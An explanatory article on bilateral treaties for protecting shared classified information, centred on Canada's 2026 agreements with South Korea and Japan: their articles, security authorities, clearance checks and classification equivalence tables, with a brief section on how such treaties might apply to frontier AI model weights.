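# General security of information agreements between allied states, and which of their clauses would work for frontier AI weights

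## What is a general security of information agreement?

A general security of information agreement is a treaty in which two states promise to protect the classified information each receives from the other. Information is classified when a government grades and marks it (as SECRET, for example) because its disclosure could damage national security. Allied governments share a good deal of it, including intelligence reports, radar performance figures, and the drawings a foreign factory needs to build a part.

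At home, a government can lock a secret away, decide who sees it, inspect the places that hold it and prosecute anyone who leaks it. It loses much of this control when it shares the secret with another country. Suppose Canada sends the design of a missile component to South Korea, where the file is kept in a Korean building with Korean guards. Canadian inspectors cannot enter a Korean factory uninvited, and Canadian police cannot arrest an engineer in Busan, even if Canadian law prohibits the leak. Canada cannot really take the secret back either, since people who have read the file will still know what was in it after it is returned.

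In a general security of information agreement, one state (the receiving state) promises to protect secret information that another state (the originating state) shares with it. The receiving state uses its own laws, vetting and inspectors to do this. The originating state has to take the receiving state's word for most of what happens to the information after that.

### Who may see the information

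Canada and South Korea signed a fairly typical agreement on 25 February 2026, and it took effect on 12 June 2026. The text is in the Canada Treaty Series as *Agreement between the Government of Canada and the Government of the Republic of Korea* (2026). Its first article defines the basic terms, most of which also appear, with small changes, in Canada's treaty with Japan.

Classified information is information that one of the two states has given a classification level, which sets how strictly people must guard it, and that needs protection in the interest of national security. It can take almost any form, including speech, paper, electronic files, equipment and "technology". Copies, translations and unfinished work also count.

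Access then depends on need-to-know, the rule that a person may see a piece of classified information only if their official duties require it. Article 6 forbids either state to grant access because of rank, appointment or clearance alone. A general whose duties do not involve the missile programme may not see its classified information, and neither may a fully vetted engineer who works on a different project.

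Vetting produces two kinds of clearance. A personnel security clearance is a state's finding that a person may see classified information up to a given level. A facility security clearance is a state's finding that a contractor's site can protect such information up to a given level. A facility clearance covers a particular site, so a company with one cleared plant cannot move the work to another office on the strength of that clearance. Each state makes both findings under its own laws. The Canada–Korea agreement contains no common test of character and no common specification for a safe or a server room, so Korean law and practice determine what a Korean clearance requires.

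### The articles in order

The Canada–Korea agreement has 21 articles and is 13 pages long in English. The articles roughly follow the life of the information, from grading and transport to storage, use by companies and possible loss.

| Article | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1. Definitions | Fixes the meaning of twelve terms |
| 2. Objective and scope | Covers information that passes between the two governments, from a government to a contractor in the other country, or between contractors in the two countries |
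| 3. Security authorities | Names one government body on each side to run the agreement |
| 4. Classification levels | Has the originating state grade and mark its information, and matches the two states' levels in a table |
| 5. Protection and use | Holds the receiving state to at least the protection it gives its own information of the same level, and to the purpose for which it got the information |
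| 6. Access | Requires a need-to-know, a clearance where the level calls for one, and a security briefing |
| 7. Transmission | Allows only approved couriers or other means that both sides accept |
| 8. Translation, reproduction and destruction | Forbids copying or translating without the originating state's written consent, and governs return and destruction |
| 9. Classified contracts | Lists what the receiving state must check before a contractor gets anything |
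| 10. Contract security clauses | Lists the security terms that every such contract must contain |
| 11. Security requirements in contracts | Sends a description of those requirements to the authority in the contractor's home state |
| 12. Security assurances | Lets each state obtain the other's written confirmation that a contractor holds a valid clearance |
| 13. Evaluations and consultations | Allows the two states to visit each other and judge how well the rules work, if both agree |
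| 14. International visits | Sets the procedure for individuals who visit the other country's facilities, normally with 30 working days' notice |
| 15. Third countries | Bars the receiving state from passing the information to a third country, its people or its companies without the originating state's written consent |
| 16. Loss or compromise | Obliges the receiving state to report a possible leak immediately, investigate it and pass on the result |
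| 17. Costs | Leaves each state to pay its own |
| 18. Implementing arrangements | Lets officials agree more detailed rules beneath the treaty |
| 19. Other agreements | Leaves existing agreements between the two states as they were, apart from any that the text expressly changes |
| 20. Disputes | Sends every dispute to consultation between the two states |
| 21. Final provisions | Covers entry into force, amendment, a joint review at least every five years, and termination |

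Articles 9 to 12, which make up a large share of the text, cover contractors. Much defence information is of little use to a ministry until a company uses it to build, repair or integrate something, so a treaty that bound only civil servants would leave out many of the people who hold the secrets.

Under Article 21, either state can end the agreement with six months' notice, but information already exchanged stays protected unless the originating state decides otherwise. Without this rule, a state could end its duty to protect the information by leaving the agreement, which would make it a poor choice to receive anything that stays useful for a long time.

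### No duty to share

None of these articles obliges either state to share classified information. Article 2(2) of the Canada–Korea text rules out any reading that would compel a state to provide it. Canada's treaty with Japan (*Agreement Between the Government of Canada and the Government of Japan*, Canada Treaty Series, 2026) puts the same rule in Article 1(1), before the definitions.

The US rules for companies that hold US classified information deal with foreign governments in section 117.19 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under that section, a security agreement does not commit a government to share information or authorize officials to release it, and the decision to release is separate from the agreement.

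Suppose an American company wants to offer an allied state a system whose sale would eventually involve classified data. Before making the proposal, the company needs the US government's authorization to disclose. It must get separate permission to export from the export regulator. Before it signs a contract with a foreign company, it must also ask, through its own government's security agency, for the foreign government's assurance that the other company's facility holds a clearance. The treaty between the two states makes these steps possible but doesn't replace them.

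Vice Admiral James Syring, head of the US Missile Defense Agency, similarly told Congress that release to a foreign government requires both an explicit authorization and an information-sharing agreement, in an answer quoted in *Sharing Classified Info with Foreign Governments* (Aftergood, 2017). Aftergood adds that officials sometimes request and obtain exceptions to the national disclosure policy, and that the recipients are not always allies.

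A general security of information agreement only sets the conditions for sharing information. The two states still choose how much to share, which could be very little. By contrast, according to Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018), the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) agree to exchange by default all the signals intelligence they gather. Agencies collect signals intelligence by intercepting communications and other electronic signals.

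States seem to sign these agreements mostly to avoid negotiating the same conditions again for every sale, project and briefing. With the treaty in place, officials can treat the basic terms of protection as settled and debate whether releasing a particular document is wise. The treaty is also easier to sign because it doesn't require either government to share anything. A government can conclude one with a partner it trusts only moderately and limit what it sends to moderately sensitive information.

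### The layers beneath the treaty

A 13-page treaty is too short to specify which encryption device to use or who signs for a crate at an airport. It also doesn't bind companies by itself, because its parties are two governments. Several further layers of rules set these details and place duties on companies.

Implementing arrangements rank directly below the treaty. Under Article 18 of the Canada–Korea agreement, the security authorities on each side may conclude them. The competent authorities, which are other government bodies that handle classified information in their own fields, may also do so, but their arrangements must be subordinate to the treaty. Article 19 of the Canada–Japan agreement requires the two governments to make a procedural arrangement and leaves any additional implementing arrangements to the competent authorities.

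For a large or complicated project, the Canada–Korea agreement provides for a project security instruction, which compiles the security rules and procedures for that project so that everyone working on it follows the same ones. The two security authorities write it together and annex it to the contract.

The contract imposes the obligations on a company, and Article 10 lists the minimum security clauses it must contain. The contractor may show the information only to people who have a clearance, a need-to-know and a briefing. It may use the information only for that contract, and may not pass it to a third country without the written consent of the originating state's authority. The contract must also specify how the information is sent, how foreign visitors apply to visit, how the local authority inspects the site and what happens to the material when the contract ends. If the contractor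 suspects a leak, it must tell the security authority of the state where it is based, which then informs the originating government.

US regulations provide standard clauses for the same purpose in section 117.19, with blanks for the country's name. An American company must include them in any classified contract it awards to a foreign company. The foreign company promises not to release the material to a third party without authorization, to protect it to a standard equivalent to the releasing government's, and to use it only for the purpose for which it was provided unless that government consents. The final clause requires the company to include substantially the same terms in its own subcontracts, so a promise between two governments can extend to a small supplier several contracts down the line, even if its managers have never heard of the treaty.

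The weak point of this arrangement is that each layer depends on someone in the receiving state to enforce it, whether a ministry, an inspector or the company's own facility security officer. The originating state sees little of this enforcement directly.

### Military and general agreements

The American regulation names two types of treaty, the general security of information agreement and the general security of military information agreement, which differ in scope. Canada's treaty with Japan covers "any information" to which either state has assigned a security classification, while its treaty with South Korea covers only military or defence information. A classified diplomatic assessment of a trade negotiation could therefore be shared under the treaty with Japan, but the treaty with South Korea would cover it only if it counted as military or defence information.

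The two treaties are otherwise similar. Both name authorities, match classification levels, restrict third parties, regulate contractors and require reports of leaks, so the Korean text can serve as a model for agreements of both types. Titles don't reliably show which type a treaty is, since neither of these two has the word "general" in its name. US agreements from before about 1970 generally covered all classified information, while most of those from the next few decades covered only classified military information. The distinction matters a good deal for anything that civilians develop and sell and that also has military uses.

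### History and spread

States have made these agreements since at least the early Cold War. Canada has negotiated them for more than seven decades, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *International bilateral security instruments*. The best documented early American example is the 1961 General Security Agreement between the United States and the United Kingdom, concluded through an exchange of letters between the British ambassador, Harold Caccia, and the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk.

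The American letter contains four pledges. The recipient will not release the information to a third government without approval, will give it substantially the same protection as the releasing government does, will use it only for the purpose given, and will respect private rights such as patents, copyrights and trade secrets. An industrial annex covered classified contracts, including cases where a company in one country had owners from the other. The outline is still recognisable sixty-five years later. The treaty between Canada and Japan has a counterpart to each of the four pledges. The one between Canada and South Korea has no clause on private rights, even though it deals extensively with industry.

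For decades, the public could not read the 1961 agreement. The British government told Parliament in 2000 that it was still classified. In 2007 Britain and the United States signed a defence trade treaty that referred to the "principles established under the General Security Agreement", but researchers at Privacy International could find no published text of those principles. The US State Department released the agreement only after Privacy International and a Yale Law School clinic sued for records in July 2017. The Netherlands' August 1960 agreement with the United States also stayed secret, at American request, until the two countries replaced it with a public treaty in 2018.

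The United States still does not list the countries that have signed such agreements with it because, according to section 117.19 in the eCFR, "Confidentiality requested by some foreign governments prevents a listing". The same section provides for contractors to consult classified agreements for official purposes, so in some cases the text is secret too. Nobody outside government can say how many agreements exist, and the published ones may not be a fair sample of the rest. Clauses that appear in every public text are probably standard, but a clause that appears in none of them may still exist in an unpublished agreement.

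The publicly visible agreements suggest steady growth. Canada alone signed or brought into force three between January and October 2026. Its treaty with Japan, signed in Tokyo in July 2025, took effect on 15 January. One with South Korea followed in June, replacing an agreement from 1999. On 13 October the government announced an agreement with Greece, which was not yet in force (Public Services and Procurement Canada, *Canada and Greece sign General Security of Information Agreement*, 2026).

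The Greek announcement mentions defence intelligence and technical data on weapons systems, but it presents market access for Canadian companies as the main benefit. Companies cannot easily compete for classified work in a country whose government has no basis for trusting them with classified documents. Canada also belongs to the Multinational Industrial Security Working Group, a network of security officials that tries to make such work easier by developing common templates and exchange procedures for international programmes. Its members include every NATO country except Iceland, along with Australia, Austria, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore and Switzerland.

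International organisations make similar commitments. On 19 November 2026, NATO concluded an arrangement with Moldova to protect the classified information they exchange (NATO, 2026). The arrangement ranks below a treaty. The news agency MOLDPRES reported in *Republica Moldova și NATO au semnat un aranjament pentru protecția informațiilor clasificate* that it implements a security agreement Moldova and NATO signed in October 1994. It sets common procedures for access, transmission and the investigation of incidents. The head of Moldova's intelligence service signed it with the director of NATO's Office of Security. Moldova is neutral under its constitution, so the case shows that a state can make such an arrangement without joining an alliance.

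### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that make up an AI model. A frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, has many billions of them, stored in computer files. Anyone who copies the files can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's permission or any monitoring it applies to its customers. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. If a company in one allied state wanted to run its best model in a data centre in another, or an allied government wanted a copy for its own secure computers, another state would be guarding the weights under its own law. The home government would then be in roughly the position Canada was in with its missile design in Seoul. A general security of information agreement might give the home government a promise that the weights will be protected, a named body responsible for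 protecting them, and a way to extend that promise to the company that runs the data centre. However, weights usually belong to a company, whereas these treaties protect information that a government has classified.

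## Which body speaks for each state?

Many government offices handle secrets, and a foreign official cannot easily tell which of them may make promises for the state. A general security of information agreement solves this by naming one authority on each side. For example, a Korean air force officer might assure a Canadian company, perhaps correctly, that a Korean supplier is safe to work with. Under Article 12 of Canada's agreement with Korea in the Canada Treaty Series, Canada must still withhold a classified contract from that supplier until Korea's named authority confirms that the supplier meets the security requirements.

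Each state also learns whom to ask for the consents the treaty requires. Korea can seek approval for a new use of Canadian information through Canada's named authority or another Canadian body that handles such information, but only the named authority can allow the information to go to a third country. If a contractor wants to share the information with a contractor in a third country, the Korean and Canadian authorities must both agree.

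Governments reorganise often, so the Canada–Korea agreement extends each designation to any successor body and has the two states report changes through diplomatic channels. Canada's entry already lists one department under both its legal name, Public Works and Government Services, and its public name, Public Services and Procurement Canada.

### National, designated and competent authorities

The national security authority is responsible for the agreement as a whole, but its duties vary considerably. Under the Korean agreement, which calls it the "security authority", it administers the treaty, and each state uses it to clear and inspect its contractors. The agreement with Japan in the Canada Treaty Series gives it a much smaller role, as "a point of coordination and liaison". According to the UK government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020), the British authority has ultimate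 responsibility for classified information that crosses borders. It negotiates the general agreements, takes most foreign enquiries about the clearances of British contractors' staff, and receives reports when a partner's information may have leaked.

A designated security authority deals with industry, explaining the national rules to companies and helping them comply. Canada's is part of the procurement department, Public Services and Procurement Canada. According to *Chapter 9* of the department's manual for contractors, it approves the release of classified information to foreign companies, supplies the security clauses for their contracts and approves shipments. In some countries the national security authority also does this job. In the United States the Pentagon's policy office holds the role. It delegates some tasks to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), including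 work with the Multinational Industrial Security Working Group, according to DCSA's *International Programs*.

The competent authorities handle information in their own fields. In Britain they are usually the senior security advisers of individual departments, who put the protective measures in place and are responsible for them. Britain also gives its National Cyber Security Centre the job of approving encryption and communication systems. Neither of Canada's two agreements lists the competent authorities. The states notify each other of them separately, so a reader of the public text cannot tell who would check a given factory.

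Which body represents a state can also depend on the type of agreement. In Britain, the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, negotiates treaties that cover all classified information. The Ministry of Defence negotiates narrower defence arrangements, which often have only the status of a memorandum of understanding. A foreign government may therefore have to deal with different British bodies depending on which document covers its information.

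### What the choice of body means

| State | National security authority | Main work of the organisation around it | Who inspects contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Public Services and Procurement Canada; the Korean agreement specifies its International Industrial Security Directorate | Buying goods and services for the government | The directorate under the Korean agreement, competent authorities under the Japanese one |
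| South Korea | Intelligence Planning Directorate of the Korean Defense Intelligence Agency | Defence intelligence, within the Ministry of National Defense | The directorate |
| Japan | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Diplomacy | Competent authorities |
| United Kingdom | Government Security Group in the Cabinet Office | Security policy for the whole government | Each department for its own suppliers |

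Canada gives the job to people who know contracts. They can write security terms into a contract and withhold it until the company complies, which gives them strong leverage over any firm that wants government work. They are less likely to have specialist knowledge of fields such as radar or cryptography, and would have to borrow it from other departments. Their independence is also open to question, because the same department handles purchasing and wants Canadian companies to win foreign orders.

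Korea's directorate belongs to an intelligence agency, so it should know more about who is trying to steal the information. But the Canada–Korea agreement sets no standard for the directorate's staff or skills, and the directorate's legal powers over a company come from Korean law. It also answers to a ministry that uses weapons and has an interest in their delivery. A military body suits a treaty limited to military and defence information. It might have much less power over a civilian company with no defence contracts, which matters for AI developers.

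Japan's foreign ministry is less involved in procurement than either of these, and it has diplomats who can resolve a disagreement over what a clause means. But it has no obvious power over contractors, and it may be reluctant to give an ally bad news because its job is to maintain good relations with allies.

The British authority, in the Cabinet Office, can set one policy for every department and has no weapons programme of its own to protect. The Government Security Group's *Exchanging classified information internationally* confirms that it still had this policy role in August 2025. Each department is still responsible for the foreign secrets that it and its contractors hold, and the Cabinet Office relies on the department to know what happens on its contractors' premises.

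Of the four designs, Britain's seems the best protected against commercial pressure, and Korea's has the fewest steps between the body that inspects and the body that answers a foreign government. Neither advantage is much evidence of how well the inspectors do their work.

### How a query travels

Suppose an American company wants a British firm to make a classified part for a US defence programme. Once the company has the necessary export authorization, its security officer fills in a form with the British site's name and address, a security contact there, the level of clearance required and the reason for the request, including the contract. Under the procedure in DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, the officer emails the form to DCSA, which raises the request with the British government.

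The American request can go to the Cabinet Office or the Ministry of Defence. The ministry's Industry Security Assurance Centre, which keeps the database of cleared sites, answers requests about defence suppliers. If the British site already holds the clearance, British officials tell the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which can tell the American company. If it doesn't, Britain may start the clearance process, provided that the American request asks for this. The British firm cannot start the process alone, because the UK Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2024) requires a sponsor, such as a British department or a foreign government that has a security agreement with Britain.

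A British company that wants to check a foreign supplier can also go to the same centre, which contacts the foreign national security authority, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Assurance Centre*.

A confirmation that a contractor is cleared can go out of date, so DCSA has the American company repeat the query every year. The Canada–Korea agreement addresses this by requiring an authority to tell its counterpart promptly if it suspends or withdraws a clearance it has confirmed. The authority must also answer a clearance query within five working days, unless the two states agree otherwise. If the contractor has no suitable clearance, the authority must assess the contractor and decide whether to grant one.

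The decision to share can take much longer than five days. Public Services and Procurement Canada warns companies that its review of a proposed foreign disclosure may take several months, depending on the information. When the foreign firm already holds a clearance, the home government's decision is therefore likely to take the longest.

The UK government does not issue security clearance certificates to companies, and insists that assurances about a site pass between governments, although it would be faster for the British firm to email a certificate straight to its American customer. A certificate would still look valid after the clearance behind it had lapsed, whereas the authority can check its current records. The firm also wants the contract, so it has a reason to overstate its security. And because the treaty binds governments, the other state can complain to the government whose authority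 gave a careless assurance, while a false statement by a company might lead only to a contract dispute.

There is also a security reason. The UK Ministry of Defence treats a company's facility clearance status as sensitive because it could point spies towards the site. A cleared company may disclose its status only to British government personnel and other cleared suppliers, and may not mention it in advertising.

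### An authority that cannot inspect

Suppose Canada hears that a Japanese contractor has been careless with Canadian drawings. It can write to Japan's foreign ministry, but the Canada–Japan agreement leaves inspections to the competent authorities, so the ministry has to pass the question on. If the competent authority replies that all is well, the diplomats have little basis for disagreeing, because they have never seen the factory. They then send Canada an official answer.

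The agreement reduces this problem by placing duties directly on the competent authorities. They must inspect a contractor's facility before the contractor receives the information and periodically afterwards, and make sure that the contractor maintains the required protection. The relevant competent authority also gives the assurance that a particular official may receive a secret, without going through the foreign ministry. If the two states' competent authorities cannot settle a disagreement over one of their implementing arrangements, it goes to the two governments. Security officials from one state may visit the other's facilities only if both states consent.

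The Korean arrangement avoids the relay because one authority clears the site, inspects it and answers the query. One weakness is that the authority vouches for its own work, and the treaty doesn't require a second Korean body to check it.

### Responsibility split among ministries

In Britain each department clears and oversees its own suppliers, so one department could be unaware of a supplier's poor record with another. The government reduces this risk with a common security standard for all departments. When a department ends a contract because the supplier broke its security conditions, UK Ministry of Defence guidance requires notice to both the Industry Security Assurance Centre and the Cabinet Office. This should stop the worst offenders from moving unnoticed to another ministry, but a supplier with repeated smaller lapses could keep its contract, in which case this notice would not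 be required.

The problem has been more complex in Japan. The head of each ministry or agency is responsible for the specially designated secrets it holds, and the defence ministry alone has three categories of secret based on different laws. The *Defense Industrial Security Manual* (2023) describes the resulting rules for industry as complicated. The Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency (ATLA), which buys equipment for Japan's armed forces, wrote the manual to gather those rules in one place, partly so that foreign governments and companies could understand them.

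Hughes and Ogi (2026) recount in *Japan's Information Security and Defence Reforms* that for decades Japan's defence establishment shared secrets only with its own personnel and a small group of traditional contractors. It imposed clearance procedures through internal directives and contract clauses, and saw no urgent need for a wider law. Hughes and Ogi argue that Japanese practice was often better than foreign critics assumed. Even so, one ministry's directives are of limited use once other ministries and new companies need access.

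Japan has since centralised part of the vetting. In January 2024 the Cabinet Secretariat (2024) listed a single investigating function among the features of a planned clearance system for economic security information, such as secrets about critical infrastructure. The law creating the system took effect on 16 May 2025, and the Cabinet Office now vets both officials and company employees under it, according to *Japan launches economic security clearance system amid privacy woes*, a Kyodo news agency report carried by APP. Because one office does the vetting, applicants cannot look for a more lenient ministry. But a separate law still covers defence and diplomatic secrets.

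### An authority whose ministry wants the contract

Public Services and Procurement Canada says its security agreements should help Canadian companies win classified work abroad and encourage foreign investment. The same part of the department tells foreign governments whether a Canadian company is fit to hold their secrets, and a company it rejects may lose the work. Britain's Industry Security Assurance Centre similarly serves the defence ministry's procurement organisation, and Japan's ATLA both buys equipment and writes the security rules for its suppliers.

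None of these bodies reports a case of an official passing a weak company for commercial reasons, but outsiders would probably not hear of one. Departments also have some reason to be strict. If one vouches for careless firms, all of its country's companies could lose access to foreign contracts, though only if the foreign government finds out.

British rules separate the decision to clear a site from the decision to buy. The Industry Security Assurance Centre decides on the clearance, and the project team cannot waive it. If the centre refuses, the team must choose another bidder or run the competition again. When its checks raise concerns about a company, the centre must record why it granted or denied the clearance. The UK Ministry of Defence also bars buyers from favouring companies that already hold a clearance, so the project team has less reason to press the centre to clear its preferred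 firm early.

Both sides of this divide still work for the same ministry. A foreign government that worries about this can ask for a joint evaluation visit, if its agreement provides for one, or send less sensitive material. Putting the national security authority outside the buying ministry is the more thorough remedy. Britain has done this with the Cabinet Office, although the Cabinet Office still depends on the buying ministry to report what goes wrong.

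## How is one state's classification level matched to another's?

Canada marks its secrets TOP SECRET, SECRET or CONFIDENTIAL, while South Korea's military uses three numbered grades. A Korean officer who receives a Canadian file marked SECRET needs to know which Korean storage rules apply and which colleagues may read it. An equivalence table, which matches one state's classification levels to the other's, provides the answer. The one in Canada's agreement with Korea in the Canada Treaty Series has three rows:

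| South Korea | Canada (English) | Canada (French) |
|---|---|---|
| 군사Ⅰ급비밀 (Military Secret, Grade I) | TOP SECRET | TRÈS SECRET |
| 군사Ⅱ급비밀 (Military Secret, Grade II) | SECRET | SECRET |
| 군사Ⅲ급비밀 (Military Secret, Grade III) | CONFIDENTIAL | CONFIDENTIEL |

The originating state chooses the level under its own law. The receiving state finds that level in the table and applies its own rules for the matching one. If Canada marks a radar manual SECRET, Korea guards it as Grade II. Korean officials can't lower the manual to Grade III, but they don't have to learn the Canadian rules for SECRET files. The same rows apply in reverse to Korean files sent to Canada.

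### Marking and re-marking

A foreign marking may mean little to the people who handle a document every day, so many states add their own. The Korean agreement allows the receiving state to do this if the new marking is at least equivalent to the original. Canada's agreement with Japan in the Canada Treaty Series requires it where practicable, and the receiving state must also mark the information with the providing state's name. A spoken briefing can't be marked, so the providing state tells the receiving state the classification level, in writing if asked.

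The UK government tells its officials not to put a British classification on foreign information, though they may consider a dual marking if they have added British classified material to the document. Under the eCFR's *Marking requirements*, American contractors may keep the foreign marking or assign a US level that gives at least as much protection. The front and back of the document must show the equivalent US level and the country of origin in English.

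When US classified material goes abroad, the standard contract clauses in CustomsMobile's *International security requirements* require the foreign company to re-mark it with its own government's equivalent marking. A British subcontractor's contract could therefore require a British marking that British government guidance rules out. The two governments would presumably have to resolve this conflict in the project's security instructions.

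Re-marking makes a document easier to handle, but it can hide which country the information came from. Recipients need to know this because foreign secrets carry duties that domestic ones don't, including the ban on passing them to a third country. Britain puts the prefix "UK" on the classified documents it sends abroad. American contractors who use foreign secrets in a US document must label each passage containing them with the country and level, so "(UK-C)" marks a passage of British CONFIDENTIAL information.

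### Who may lower a level

Under Article 5 of the Canada–Korea agreement, the receiving state may not downgrade or declassify information without the originating state's prior written consent. It may give the information a higher marking without asking. The originating state must report any change it makes to the classification level.

If Korea could downgrade a Canadian file from Grade II to Grade III, it could open the file to people it had vetted less strictly. Korean officials may also not know why Canada chose the original level. For example, a harmless-looking list of test dates could reveal a missile's weakness to someone who knew what else had happened on those days.

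The US rule applies the same principle to documents that mix foreign secrets with other material. Nobody may declassify such a document, or downgrade it below the highest level of foreign information in it, without written approval from the government that supplied the information. A paragraph of British information can therefore delay the release of a whole American report unless someone removes it.

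The weakness of this rule is that the originating state has little reason to review its old markings, and the articles on levels and protection in the Korean agreement don't require it to. If Canada classifies a file too highly, the file stays at that level in South Korea until Canada lowers it, perhaps at a Korean official's request.

Raising a level is also a lot of work. When an American contractor learns that material has gone from CONFIDENTIAL to SECRET, it must change the markings, notify everyone it sent the material to, and make sure its storage and networks are secure enough for SECRET.

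### Canada's PROTECTED information

The three-row table is simple because each state has three levels of classified information. Outside its classified levels, Canada also has three grades of sensitive information, PROTECTED A, B and C. According to the Government of Canada's *Levels of security*, these cover information whose exposure could injure a person or an organisation rather than the national interest. A leak of PROTECTED A information could cause injury, PROTECTED B serious injury and PROTECTED C extremely grave injury. The medical records of a missile test crew might fall into one of these grades.

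In Canada, a contractor's employee needs only "reliability status" to see PROTECTED A or B information, and an enhanced version of that status to see PROTECTED C. Classified information requires a security clearance.

Other states often have no equivalent of Canada's PROTECTED category, but their officials still need rules for handling a PROTECTED file. Canada has agreed on different rules with different partners. The table below compares its agreements with Korea and Japan to its agreement with Spain, in the Canada Treaty Series' *Protection of Classified Information* (2026). All three took effect in the first half of 2026. Each entry gives a Canadian level, and the receiving state applies its own equivalent of that level to the file.

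| Canadian marking | In South Korea | In Japan | In Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTECTED C | TOP SECRET | SECRET | SECRET |
| PROTECTED B | SECRET | CONFIDENTIAL | CONFIDENTIAL |
| PROTECTED A | CONFIDENTIAL | CONFIDENTIAL | DIFUSIÓN LIMITADA, a Spanish level below CONFIDENTIAL |

If Canada sends the same PROTECTED B file to Korea, Japan and Spain, Korea must guard it at the level it uses for Canadian SECRET files, while Japan and Spain may guard it one level lower. The file and Canada's definition of PROTECTED B are the same in each case, so the difference must come from the negotiations.

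The agreements don't explain these choices, but Canada's definitions suggest a reason. SECRET and PROTECTED B both concern "serious injury", to the nation for SECRET and to someone else for PROTECTED B. Korea's table matches levels by the severity of the harm alone, so the three PROTECTED grades correspond to the three classified levels. Spain's table puts each grade one step lower, as if harm to a person or company counted for somewhat less than similar harm to the country. Japan's does the same for PROTECTED B and C, but it has no lower level for PROTECTED A. Both approaches seem reasonable.

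Two of the agreements allow adjustments. Japan and Canada can jointly decide to treat PROTECTED information differently, and Canada can add requirements for PROTECTED A information to contracts with Spanish companies.

In Japan, the match also changes who can read the file. Article 8 of the Canada–Japan agreement requires a personnel security clearance for access to any Canadian information the treaty covers, including PROTECTED information. A Japanese official therefore needs a clearance to read a PROTECTED A file, which a Canadian contractor's employee could read with reliability status.

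Korea's PROTECTED table also applies in only one direction. Canada treats a Korean Grade II document as SECRET, never as PROTECTED B. Suppose a Korean office, with Canada's consent, copied a PROTECTED B paragraph into a Grade II report and later sent the report to Ottawa. Unless the report identified the paragraph as Canadian, officials there would have to guard their own PROTECTED B information as SECRET.

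Britain and Canada recognise no equivalence between Canada's PROTECTED A and B grades and Britain's OFFICIAL and OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE markings for their related frigate programmes, according to the UK Government's *Arrangements for the Handling and Transmission of Classified and Protected Information* (2023). They set out the protections in contract clauses and programme instructions instead. People who see the information need basic recruitment checks, which cover identity, nationality, right to work, employment history and criminal records. Their companies don't need a facility security clearance.

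Under the Government of Canada's *Contract Security Manual* (2020), Canada may also award contracts at PROTECTED A or B to suppliers in a limited set of countries that have suitable security and privacy laws but no agreement with Canada on PROTECTED information. Officials decide each case separately.

### Levels that one state lacks

Many states have a fourth level, RESTRICTED, below CONFIDENTIAL. The United States has no such level, and its rules in the eCFR generally allow only TOP SECRET, SECRET and CONFIDENTIAL as terms for classified information. Canada abolished its RESTRICTED level. According to Forces News' *What are the MOD's security classifications?*, Britain had both RESTRICTED and CONFIDENTIAL in a six-tier system that it replaced in 2014. It now uses OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. All three countries still receive RESTRICTED information from allies and have to protect it.

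Britain generally protects foreign CONFIDENTIAL information as SECRET. Its March 2020 guidance warns officials that someone who follows the British rules too literally might ask a foreign partner's staff to hold SECRET clearances before those staff can see their own country's CONFIDENTIAL material.

Britain puts foreign RESTRICTED information into a lower category of its own, OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, with some additional controls. Staff may not discuss it in public places or on ordinary phone lines, and may send it over the open internet only with an approved means of protection. British officials can sometimes email their own OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE documents without encryption, but generally not foreign RESTRICTED ones. The UK Government's *Protecting international RESTRICTED classified information* (2020) also requires accredited computer systems and bans personal devices.

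The United States tends to start by placing foreign RESTRICTED information at a higher level, then relax the handling rules. Many of its security agreements require this information to be protected as US CONFIDENTIAL, according to the eCFR's marking rule for contractors (version current in July 2026). A separate eCFR directive requires government agencies to classify the information but lets them handle it less strictly than US CONFIDENTIAL if that still satisfies the government that sent it. Staff can then mark it "Modified Handling Authorized". If no agreement requires contractors to treat the information as classified, they may handle it as information given "in confidence", which they may show only to people who need it for the contract.

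The two approaches may produce similar safeguards, since Britain adds controls to a low level and the United States removes them from a higher one. Differing clearance rules can still cause trouble for companies. A few governments demand facility or personnel clearances even for RESTRICTED work, but Britain doesn't grant clearances at that level. A British company facing this demand has to explain this to its customer and, where the contract requires some vetting, offer a basic recruitment check for its staff. The UK government says a company shouldn't lose the chance to bid because it lacks a clearance it doesn't need, but a foreign buyer whose own rules require one may find that hard to accept.

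Canada mostly leaves the details to contracts. The foreign security authority normally puts its requirements into the contract clauses, and the Canadian company adds the country's name to the marking, as in "Restricted (Italy)". Canada's agreement with Spain is simpler. It matches DIFUSIÓN LIMITADA with PROTECTED A, so Canadian officials can use an existing domestic grade for Spanish information at this level.

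### Japan's economic-security category

States also create new categories. Japan's *Act on the Protection and the Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information* (2024), the law behind its new clearance system, created one for critical economic security information. The category covers unpublished information about protecting important infrastructure and supply chains, if disclosing it could damage national security. It excludes defence secrets received from the United States and specially designated secrets. Officials can designate information for up to five years at a time and in principle for no more than 30 years in total, according to an outline from Japanese Law Translation.

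CISTEC's *重要経済安保情報の保護及び活用に関する法律の概要* (2025), an overview by a Japanese trade-control organisation, describes how a 2024 law extended protection to information at the CONFIDENTIAL level. Japan's 2013 law on specially designated secrets covers only information that the country's international agreements match to TOP SECRET and SECRET.

Canada and Japan signed their agreement in July 2025, less than two months after the new law took effect, and included the category in their table:

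| Canada | Japan |
|---|---|
| TOP SECRET | GOKUHI (KIMITSU) or TOKUTEI HIMITSU (KIMITSU) |
| SECRET | GOKUHI or TOKUTEI HIMITSU |
| CONFIDENTIAL | HI or JUYO KEIZAI AMPO JOHO |

TOKUTEI HIMITSU are specially designated secrets, and JUYO KEIZAI AMPO JOHO is critical economic security information. A Canadian official who receives a file with the new JUYO KEIZAI AMPO JOHO marking protects it as CONFIDENTIAL. A Canadian CONFIDENTIAL file sent to Japan matches two Japanese categories, and the table doesn't specify which to use. The choice might depend on the file's subject.

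A table written before 2024 could not include the new category. The Canada–Japan agreement addresses such problems by requiring each state to report changes in its law that affect protection. The two governments must then consult on whether to amend the treaty.

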